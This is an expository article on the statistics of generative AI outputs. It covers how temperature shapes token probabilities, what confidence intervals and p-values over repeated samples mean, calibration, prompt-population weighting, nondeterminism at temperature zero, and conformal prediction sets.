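# Statistical uncertainty for the outputs of generative AI models: what a confidence statement can mean

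## Generative models as probability distributions, and the statistics used to test them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from existing examples. Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate text, and Stable Diffusion generates images. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) denotes a generative model by $\hat p$. The model takes an input $x$, such as a typed question, and returns a sample $Y \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid x)$. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and sampling does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

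Statisticians have long used tools such as confidence intervals, hypothesis tests and calibration checks for quantities that vary by chance. The arithmetic carries over to generative models with little trouble. Interpreting the resulting number is harder, because it requires knowing where the randomness comes from.

### From a prompt to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, beginning with the user's prompt, the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities for the next token:

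$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T > 0$ is the temperature, which the user or the operator sets. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Its probabilities at three temperatures are:

| Candidate token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
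|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same at every temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and in the limit $T \to 0$ that token has probability 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding (picking the top token every time). A high temperature flattens the distribution towards equal probability for every token.

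To choose a token, the program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose piece contains the number. It appends that token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats the process until it draws an end-of-text marker. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before each draw and rescale the remaining probabilities. Temperature and rules like this make up the decoding settings. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that changing the temperature amounts to changing the language model.

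The probability of a whole text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \hat p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Their probabilities are too many to list, but the product rule determines each one. The output distribution is this full set of probabilities for one prompt under fixed decoding settings.

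The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A text of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has probability 0.12. A low probability need not mean doubt about the content, because the distribution spreads its probability over many wordings of the same message. For example, "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" are different outputs with the same meaning. For most purposes, one therefore groups outputs with the same meaning into semantic classes and adds up the probabilities within each class. This total is the generation frequency of the class.

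Most image generators are diffusion models, which produce samples differently. Developers add random noise to real images, step by step, until only noise is left, and train a network to undo the steps one at a time. To make a new image, the program starts with new random noise and applies the learned steps to it, so different starting noise produces a different image.

### One hundred answers about the capital of Scotland

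Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Scotland 100 times, with the same wording and settings and in a new conversation each time. Ninety answers are "Edinburgh" and ten are something else, such as "Glasgow".

One must first name the estimand, the exact quantity being estimated. Here it is $\theta$, the probability that this model, with these settings and this wording, outputs an answer in the class "Edinburgh". The natural estimate of $\theta$ is 0.90. Another hundred calls might give 87 or 93 such answers, and a confidence interval expresses this variation as a range of values for $\theta$.

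Such a range is a 95% interval because of the procedure that produces it. If one repeated the procedure many times, computing a new interval from each new batch of calls, 95% of the intervals would contain $\theta$. This share is called the coverage. Any single interval either contains $\theta$ or does not, so coverage describes the long run of intervals and not any one of them, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, following the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

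For a count such as 90 out of 100, the standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. It assumes that the calls are independent and that $\theta$ is the same in each, so the count follows a binomial distribution. The lower limit is the value of $\theta$ at which the probability of 90 or more "Edinburgh" answers is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which the probability of 90 or fewer is 2.5%. This gives an interval from about 0.82 to 0.95. The method is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. When the assumptions hold, its coverage is never below 95% but is often somewhat higher, which makes the interval a little wider than necessary.

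This interval does not show whether Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, because it is calculated only from the numbers 90 and 100. If a model answered "Sydney" 90 times out of 100 when asked for the capital of Australia, the interval would also run from 0.82 to 0.95, even though Sydney is not the capital. With 900 "Edinburgh" answers out of 1,000, the interval narrows to roughly 0.88 to 0.92. The larger sample estimates the output distribution more precisely but still doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

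Temperature also shows that a model's output probabilities are not the probabilities that its answers are true. Suppose a single token decides whether the model names "Edinburgh" or "Glasgow" as the capital of Scotland, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. By the softmax formula, the probability of "Edinburgh" rises to about 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at temperature 2, although the temperature has no bearing on which city is the capital.

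The interval also applies only to the prompt that was used, because each prompt has its own output distribution, even if it only rewords the same question. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models, used a single vignette and 30 responses for each combination of model and condition. Where all 30 showed the behaviour being studied, the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays sensible for proportions near 0 and 1, ran from 0.886 to 1. This interval describes sampling variability within that one combination, and the paper states that it should not be read as a claim about the model across scenarios.

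Trained people misread confidence intervals even in simpler settings. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and teachers of statistics. Participants often believed that an interval contains the true value with the stated probability. With a generative model, people can also mistake the wrong quantity for the true value.

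### Comparing two sets of outputs

People often want to know whether two sets of outputs differ. For example, a user who thinks the operator may have replaced the model might want to check whether the answers have changed. A two-sample test addresses this by testing the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

Suppose the old model gave "Edinburgh" 90 times out of 100 and the new one 80 times. If nothing has changed, every way of splitting the 200 answers into two groups of 100 was equally likely. A permutation test therefore shuffles the "old" and "new" labels, recomputes the difference between the groups, and repeats this many times. The difference is ten answers or more, in either direction, in about 7% of all possible shuffles, and this 7% is the test's p-value. The idea is close to Ronald Fisher's randomization test, which, as Lytsy and colleagues explain, bases its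 inference on the random assignment of treatments in an experiment.

In general, a p-value is the probability that a chosen measure of discrepancy would be at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were true. Greenland and colleagues emphasize the word "every". A small p-value indicates that the data fit the assumptions badly as a set, and the hypothesis of interest is only one of them. The poor fit could also arise because the calls were not independent, or because the analyst tried several measures and reported the most striking one. The p-value of 0.07 is not the probability that the models are the same, since it was calculated by assuming that they are. A large p-value does not prove that they are the same either. The test above counts only "Edinburgh" answers, so it could not detect that a new model's answers were, for example, twice as long.

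### Chance, ignorance and calibration

Writers on uncertainty usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Dobriban gives a clear example of aleatoric uncertainty, in which a user asks the model to choose between A and B uniformly at random. The request is unambiguous, and no further information would help predict the answer. In the Scottish example, the randomness in each answer is aleatoric, while the observer's uncertainty about $\theta$ is epistemic and shrinks with more calls to the model. Uncertainty about which city is the capital is also epistemic, but more calls do not necessarily reduce it.

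The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not always clear. Dobriban treats the uncertainty in a request for a paragraph about "an economist" as epistemic, because the system could ask which economist the user means. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, classify ambiguous prompts under aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model could not resolve them. Both are right given what they allow the system to do. Dobriban acknowledges that the definition often depends on what one chooses not to predict. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction and ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary. This is safer because two people can agree on those choices without first agreeing on a theory of uncertainty.

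Despite these doubts, the distinction is still useful in one case. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) separates how often a model generates an answer from the answer's credence, the probability that a coherent believer would give to its being correct. The frequency comes from random decoding, while the credence concerns a fact that is already settled, and nobody can read it off the model's weights. Researchers who use the frequency as a stand-in for the credence have to assume that the two are equal at the chosen temperature. Matta and colleagues observe that much work based on repeated sampling makes this assumption without stating it.

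Even a coherent credence can be wrong about the world. Calibration is the property that ties stated probabilities to facts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on half of the days for which the forecast was a 50% chance of rain. For answers, the condition is

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q,$$

where the probability runs over a stated population of questions and answers. The 0.90 for "Edinburgh" could thus become a statement about correctness, but only by way of other questions. Someone would have to collect many questions on which the leading answer has a frequency near 0.90, look up the truth, and find that about nine in ten of those answers are correct.

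Calibration is defined relative to a population of questions, and a calibrated score may still be useless for a particular case. Matta and colleagues give the example of a system that is right on, say, 60% of a set of questions and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its scores do not distinguish good answers from bad ones, and it is overconfident on the hard questions. Calibration depends just as much on the event being predicted. Aboulalaâ notes that training pushes a language model towards calibration for the event that a certain token comes next, and a false sentence can be a very likely continuation.

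### What a confidence statement may concern

A statement of confidence about a generative model may have any of four objects:

1. One answer. The claim is that this particular output is correct or acceptable. The fact itself does not vary, so any probability attached to it has to come from a credence or from a population of similar cases.

2. The output distribution at a prompt. This was the object of the interval from 0.82 to 0.95. The model, the wording and the decoding settings stay fixed, only the draws vary, and the repetitions are further calls with the same prompt.

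3. Average behaviour over prompts. Here the analyst also treats the prompts as draws from a stated population, the prompt distribution $D$, and the estimand is an average such as $\mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\, Y \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid X)}\,[\ell(X, Y)]$, where $\ell$ scores each answer. The choice of population can change the result. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on exactly the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of questions like them.

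4. The distance between the model and real data. The comparison is between the distribution of the model's outputs and the one that produced the human texts or photographs it imitates. An analyst usually knows the second only through a finite sample, so chance enters from both sides, and a small distance would still leave open whether any given output is true.

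## Formal definitions: which distribution is being tested

The interval from 0.82 to 0.95 for "Edinburgh" applies to only one wording of the prompt. Changing the system prompt (a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text) or using a newer version of the model under the same product name can also change the output distribution. "The probability that the model gets this right" is therefore undefined until we specify which parts of the process stay fixed and which are redrawn in each repetition.

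### Prompt, output and interpretation in one tree

Herbold and Lemmerich offer a notation for making that statement. They start from a person or program with an intention, such as finding out the capital of Scotland. The intention leads to a prompt $X$, the model turns the prompt into an output $Y$, and a reader turns the output into an interpretation $Z$, such as the label "correct". The reader may be a person or a second language model used as a judge. All three are strings of tokens, so one can join them into a single sequence, with a marker after each.

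The possible sequences form a tree. Its root is the empty sequence, each edge adds one token, and each edge carries the probability of that token given everything before it. Multiplying along a path gives

$$p(x, y, z) = p(x)\; p(y \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y).$$

Only the middle factor describes the model under test. The factor $p(x)$ describes whoever writes the prompts. One user might type "Which city serves as the capital of Scotland?", another "What is the capital of Scotland?", and a third "capital scotland". The last factor describes the reader, who may or may not accept "Edinborough" as a right answer.

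A filter selects the part of the tree that an analysis is about. Formally, it assigns a whole number to every sequence, usually 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". A prefix filter keeps the sequences that begin with a given prompt, and an end-of-output filter keeps those that stop where the answer stops, before any interpretation. Multiplying the two filters keeps only the complete answers to that prompt, and their probabilities given the prompt are the output distribution of the previous section. An analyst studying the effect of prompt wording would instead keep sequences that begin with any prompt on a list. Nobody can enumerate the whole tree, so in practice an analyst samples it with, say, 100 calls, and the filter assigns each sequence the number of times it appeared, which can be more than 1.

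An objective then determines which outputs count as the same. It is a function $o(v, v')$ of two sequences. Under exact matching it equals 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Under hard clustering it equals 1 if they fall in the same group, and semantic classes are groups of this kind. Under soft clustering it is a degree of similarity between 0 and 1, which Herbold and Lemmerich recommend for essays and summaries, where answers shade into one another. For complete outputs, each output $v$ receives the score

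$$S(v) = \sum_{v'} o(v, v')\, p(v'),$$

where the sum runs over everything that the filter keeps. The framework then divides each score by the total of all scores, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model answers "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" with probability 0.5, "It is Edinburgh" with probability 0.4 and "Glasgow" with probability 0.1. Exact matching leaves these probabilities unchanged. Hard clustering gives "Glasgow" a score of 0.1 and each Edinburgh sentence a score of 0.9, which is the generation frequency of the Edinburgh class. The three scores add up to 1.9 because the Edinburgh class is counted once for each of its sentences. Dividing by 1.9 gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, so the two Edinburgh sentences together hold 0.95, and a class with more phrasings would gain still more. The divided scores are therefore a distribution over sentences, and the probability of a meaning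 is the score before division.

The framework's authors acknowledge that it builds prompts from left to right, whereas people go back and edit. They also acknowledge that it treats the model as fixed, although one could add the trained parameters as another random quantity at the root.

### One prompt or a population of prompts

The output distribution at a prompt $x$ is $P(y \mid x)$, and $\pi(x)$ is the weight that a prompt distribution gives to $x$. The joint distribution over prompts and outputs is then $\pi(x)P(y \mid x)$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this setup for its theorems, with $\mu$ as the prompt distribution. It treats the case without prompts as the one where $\mu$ gives probability 1 to the empty prompt. If a prompt distribution puts all its weight on any single prompt, the joint distribution reduces to the output distribution at that prompt.

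Two different estimands follow. One is $\theta(x)$, the probability of a correct answer at the prompt $x$. The other is its average over the population, $\theta_\pi = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\theta(x)$. Let $A$ equal 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The law of total variance connects the two levels:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid X)\big].$$

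The term $\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(\mathbb{E}[A \mid X])$ is the variance between prompts, or how much the probability of a correct answer varies from prompt to prompt. The term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid X)]$ is the variance within prompts, or how much correctness varies across repeated answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

If the three wordings of the Scottish question have equal weight, and the model is right with probability 0.9 for each of the two full sentences and 0.3 for "capital scotland", the mean is 0.7. The wordings deviate from it by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, so the variance between them is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16)/3 = 0.08. Within a wording, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.09, 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.13 on average. Together, 0.08 and 0.13 make 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3, the total variance of an answer that is right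 70% of the time.

Suppose an analyst uses only "What is the capital of Scotland?" A hundred calls with 90 right answers give an interval from 0.82 to 0.95, which already excludes 0.7. Ten thousand calls with 9,000 right answers give roughly 0.894 to 0.906. The interval closes in on $\theta(x) = 0.9$, as it should, but its coverage of 0.7, the mean over wordings, goes to zero. An analyst who used only "capital scotland" would get an interval below 0.7 instead.

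How one spends the calls matters more than how many there are. If the analyst draws $V$ wordings independently from $\pi$ and makes $R$ calls with each, the variance of the overall average is $0.08/V + 0.13/(VR)$. For 300 calls this gives:

| Use of 300 calls | Variance of the estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One random wording, 300 calls | 0.0804 | 0.28 |
| 30 random draws of a wording, 10 calls each | 0.0031 | 0.056 |
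| A new random draw for every call | 0.0007 | 0.026 |
| Each of the three wordings, 100 calls each | 0.0004 | 0.021 |

An analyst who made all 300 calls with one of the full sentences and applied the usual formula would report a standard error of 0.017, about a sixteenth of the 0.28 in the table. The design in the last row does best because it involves no random choice of wording, but it can be used only if these three wordings are the whole population.

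The same arithmetic extends to more layers. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the law twice to split the variance of a benchmark answer into parts for the question, the wording and the run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses estimates of these variance components to calculate in advance how many questions, wordings and repetitions a study needs.

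### An interval generalises only over what was redrawn

In 1973 Clark described a mistake in psychology that he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to tests of GPT-4. An experimenter who wants to compare nouns with verbs picks a few of each and finds a significant difference. A second experimenter picks other nouns and verbs. Both want to draw conclusions about all nouns and verbs, but their calculations ignore the effect of which words they picked. Intuition is a poor guide to whether that choice matters. *Can We Count on LLMs?* warns that a change that doesn't affect human performance may still affect a model's.

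The opposite mistake also occurs. A researcher who compares one output from each of several prompts will see differences even if the prompts all have the same output distribution. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers who use single samples can attribute variation from decoding to the prompt. Separating the two sources of variation requires several prompt wordings and several runs of each.

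Varying a factor is not enough either, because the variants have to represent the population that the conclusion is about. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompt as a sample from a wider universe of common prompting strategies. This is a legitimate model, but the researchers chose the families rather than drawing them at random. Three is also a very small sample. With three random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance between draws runs from about 0.27 to 39 times the estimate. A study of this size can detect an effect of wording, but its estimate of the effect's size will be very imprecise.

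A confidence statement should also specify which aspects of the judging are held fixed and which vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that language models asked to pick the better of two answers reversed 14% of their verdicts, on average, when asked again, and that about one outcome in four depended on which model did the judging. Asking the same judge ten times averages out the reversals but does not reduce the dependence on the choice of judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) observes that resampling with a fixed prompt also leaves out the effect of how the scoring instructions are phrased.

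*MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing such judges, makes the choice explicit. It describes a judge by its model and decoding settings, its prompt, its scoring rubric, the code that processes its reply, and the permitted verdicts. An audit varies the prompt, the rubric and the material being judged, and keeps the rest fixed. The audit first runs the judge repeatedly on each original item, to avoid mistaking run-to-run noise for sensitivity to the changes.

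Sometimes the analyst cannot say what stayed fixed. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried each of several commercial models 200 times within three minutes on 1 September 2026, without sending a temperature. The providers do not disclose their defaults, so the deployment record lists the decoding settings as unknown. The 200 calls therefore sample "whatever this service did at that time", which is a real distribution, but nobody can specify it well enough to draw from it again. Providers also withdraw versions. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), a study of physics questions, the researchers wanted to repeat their measurements at another temperature, but Google had withdrawn one of the two models. They used its successor, so for that model the comparison changed both the version and the temperature. Providers may also change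 a model without announcing it.

### Why temperature zero leaves some randomness

Greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero, should give each prompt one answer and leave no decoding noise to estimate.

Even if setting the temperature to zero worked perfectly, it would remove less uncertainty than it seems to. Suppose the answer is a single token, "Edinburgh" or "Glasgow". At temperature zero, the probabilities for the three wordings change from 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to 1, 1 and 0. The variance within wordings falls from 0.13 to 0, but the variance between them rises from 0.08 to 0.22, and the mean shifts from 0.70 to 0.67. Miller, whom *GYROval* (2026) quotes, warns against zero-temperature evaluation because it can move variance from the part that more samples would reduce to the part that they would not, or bias the estimate.

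In practice, the same prompt at temperature zero often gives different texts. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of adding matters. On an ordinary machine, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every step, and adding them in a different order changes the last digits of its scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

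The order of the additions changes from one call to the next mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no user controls. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that a common explanation, that the many processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Their usual computations give identical results when repeated on identical inputs.

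The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

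One can write this into the definition of the output distribution. Let $b$ stand for the state of the serving system (the batch, the chips, the software) and $q(b)$ for how often each state occurs. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_b q(b)\, P(y \mid x, b).$$

At temperature zero, each $P(\cdot \mid x, b)$ puts all its probability on a single text, but the mixture of these distributions may not. Calls made within a few minutes may share similar server conditions, which makes the Clopper-Pearson interval's assumption of independent calls less plausible. Strictly, the interval applies only to further calls made under the same pattern of load.

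Different equipment has a similar effect and can change reported scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9 points is less than three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1 point. Reasoning models are affected most because they write thousands of tokens before answering, so there are many chances for a near-tie between possible next tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the leading token changed from "know", at 49.75%, to "have",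 at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

Operators can make a model's output deterministic, but this slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program. Even in such modes, the raw scores do not always match exactly. *Vosti* (2026) compared them bit by bit and found that agreement still depended on the model, the software components and how the server divided up the work. Many of these mismatches would leave the text unchanged, since a difference in the last digit matters only when scores are nearly tied.

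Users of some current systems cannot set the temperature to zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with an economics exam, notes that OpenAI's interface rejects requests to set the temperature of its reasoning models. DeepSeek's interface accepts the setting but ignores it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes numerical noise as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which can affect results at any temperature.

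### Who chooses the prompts

The joint distribution needs a $\pi$, which the model does not provide. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, argue that evaluators should specify the population as carefully as the concept they measure. The weights can come from usage logs, a designer or an adversary, and in the Scottish example each source gives a different average from the same three probabilities. If logs show that 70% of users type "capital scotland" and the rest split evenly between the two full sentences, the average is 0.48. If a designer weights the three wordings equally, it is 0.70. If an adversary looking for failures always types "capital scotland", it is 0.30.

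Each of these numbers is right for a different question. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest using typical use as the population to learn what an ordinary user is likely to encounter, and adversarial use to help build safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues note that an evaluator who uses adversarial tests to estimate the prevalence of stereotyping in ordinary use is likely to overestimate it vastly.

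Designers' weights usually reflect convenience or balance. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 Kazakh test prompts, has between 506 and 562 in each of 11 categories of harm. Near-equal numbers make the categories easy to compare, but an average over the whole set gives each category about an eleventh of the weight, however often people ask about it. To imitate what a new user would get, the developers of the language model *BLOOM* (2022) had people write prompts that seemed reasonable and did not refine them on any model. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, according to a summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

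The difference between a designer's prompts and real ones can be partly measured. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two standard collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the collections had textual similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. Applying a clean result on the collections to deployment therefore requires a further assumption. However, the real queries are ordinary traffic, and the collections may well resemble the small malicious part of it, as they were built to do.

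### Does a population of prompts exist?

A sceptic can object that all this borrows a word from surveys that does not fit. A survey of voters can draw on an electoral roll, but no such list exists for prompts. The possible texts are unlimited, and no probability distribution can weight infinitely many of them equally. Actual use does not provide a stable distribution either, because people change what they ask as they learn what a system does well. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that once users adapt, the model becomes part of the process that generates the data. The dependence is stronger within a conversation, because each message responds to the last answer. Wallach and colleagues argue that, for this reason, one cannot simply replay the logs of an existing system to a new one.

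The objection defeats any claim about "the model's accuracy" that does not specify a population, but it is weaker against a claim about a finite record. An operator can list every request that the service received in October, draw 1,000 at random, and estimate how the model performs on October's requests. That population exists in the same sense as the electoral roll. Applying the result to November requires assuming that use stays similar. Users may adapt, which could make that assumption false but would not affect the estimate for October. To test later turns of a conversation, the record must include the earlier turns. Even then, a new model would be answering conversations that it did not help to shape.

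Before a model is released, there is no record of its use, so evaluators usually stipulate a population of prompts. They can publish a procedure that generates prompts, including its weights, so that anyone can draw new ones. The resulting interval has an exact meaning for that population, but sampling from the procedure cannot show whether it resembles any use that matters. Simulated users are a more elaborate version of this approach, and Wallach and colleagues call for careful validation before anyone treats them as typical.

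One can also decline to choose weights and report each $\theta(x)$ separately. Whatever weights one gives the three wordings, the average lies between 0.3 and 0.9. That is an honest range and often too wide to be useful, and it covers only the prompts on the list. If the weights become known later, the analyst can correct for them. With prompts from a designer's distribution $\nu$,

$$\theta_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \nu}\left[\frac{\pi(X)}{\nu(X)}\, \theta(X)\right],$$

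so equal use of the three wordings, reweighted to the logs, gives back 0.48. The correction requires $\nu(x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(x) > 0$. If users send a kind of prompt that the designer never included, the test has no answers to reweight, and the analyst has to go and collect some.

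## Theorems on prediction sets: when a set of generated answers is guaranteed to contain a correct one

An analyst who has a sample of prompts with known right answers can use it to estimate average accuracy, and also to build a prediction set for each new prompt. A prediction set is a set of candidate outputs built to contain an acceptable one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The standard method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s. Its coverage theorem assumes nothing about the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger sets.

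### Split conformal prediction

The method is easiest to follow on multiple-choice questions, because each question lists its own possible outputs. Suppose a model gives a probability to each of four options. The analyst has $n = 99$ calibration questions with known answers, which played no part in training the model, and accepts an error rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each calibration question, compute a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
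2. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\tau$. Here that is the 90th.
3. For a new question, compute the score of every option and return all options that score at most $\tau$.

If $\tau$ is 0.8, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It might contain a single option when that option has most of the probability, and three or four when the probability is spread more evenly.

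The proof is short. Let $S_{100}$ be the score of the correct option for the new question. Nobody knows its value, but the set contains the correct option exactly when $S_{100} \le \tau$. Assume that the 100 questions are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from one population. Then, if there are no ties, $S_{100}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the scores. It is at most the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 0.9. In general,

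$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{set contains the correct output}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds. The proof does not depend on what the score measures, so even a random score would give 90% coverage, but the sets would be too large to be useful.

The 90% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new calibration questions and a new test question. For a particular calibration set, coverage on future questions may be higher or lower. With 99 calibration questions and no ties, the standard deviation of this coverage across calibration sets is 3 percentage points.

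The average also runs over questions. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that the sets contain the right option for every easy question but only half of the hard ones. Coverage is 90%, but someone who asks only hard questions gets 50%. Statisticians call this average "marginal coverage", to distinguish it from "conditional coverage", which would hold for each prompt.

### Sampling until a set is good enough

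The third step requires a score for every possible output, which is impossible in practice for open-ended text. The theorem still applies to the set of all texts that score below the threshold, but nobody could write down or read that set.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the set by sampling answers one at a time. The method discards an answer if the model gave it too low a probability or if its wording overlaps too much with an answer already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. Many different texts may be acceptable answers, so an "admission function" determines which ones count.

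Suppose each answer is acceptable with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then $k$ answers all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and keeping this at or below $\varepsilon$ takes $\lceil \ln \varepsilon / \ln(1-p) \rceil$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 4 samples when $p = 0.5$ and 22 when $p = 0.1$. In practice $p$ is unknown and differs between prompts, so the rules for discarding answers and stopping sampling have to come from calibration data.

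These rules have three thresholds, and the ranking argument handles only one. Quach and colleagues therefore treat each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test, namely that it fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The p-value is the probability that a binomial count with $n$ trials and success probability $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the observed number of failures. With 100 calibration prompts and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four failures give a p-value of 0.024 and five give 0.058. At the 5% level, a single combination would pass with four failures but not with five. Trying many combinations requires a correction for multiple testing. Among those that pass, the method picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. The guarantee has two levels:

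$$P\Big(P\big(\text{set contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration data}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over new prompts and the outer one over calibration sets. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one calibration set in twenty yields rules that fail too often. Unlike the average guarantee of split conformal prediction, this protects against an unlucky calibration set. If no combination passes, the method returns no sets.

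Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. Across 100 trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, averaged over a range of targets, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples.

### Removing claims until the rest hold up

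Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, object that a set of texts is hard to interpret and act on. They instead return a single text, which represents the set of more specific statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the full truth, that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The short answer is correct exactly when its set contains the truth. Deleting detail from an answer enlarges the set, so the method can achieve coverage by deleting enough detail.

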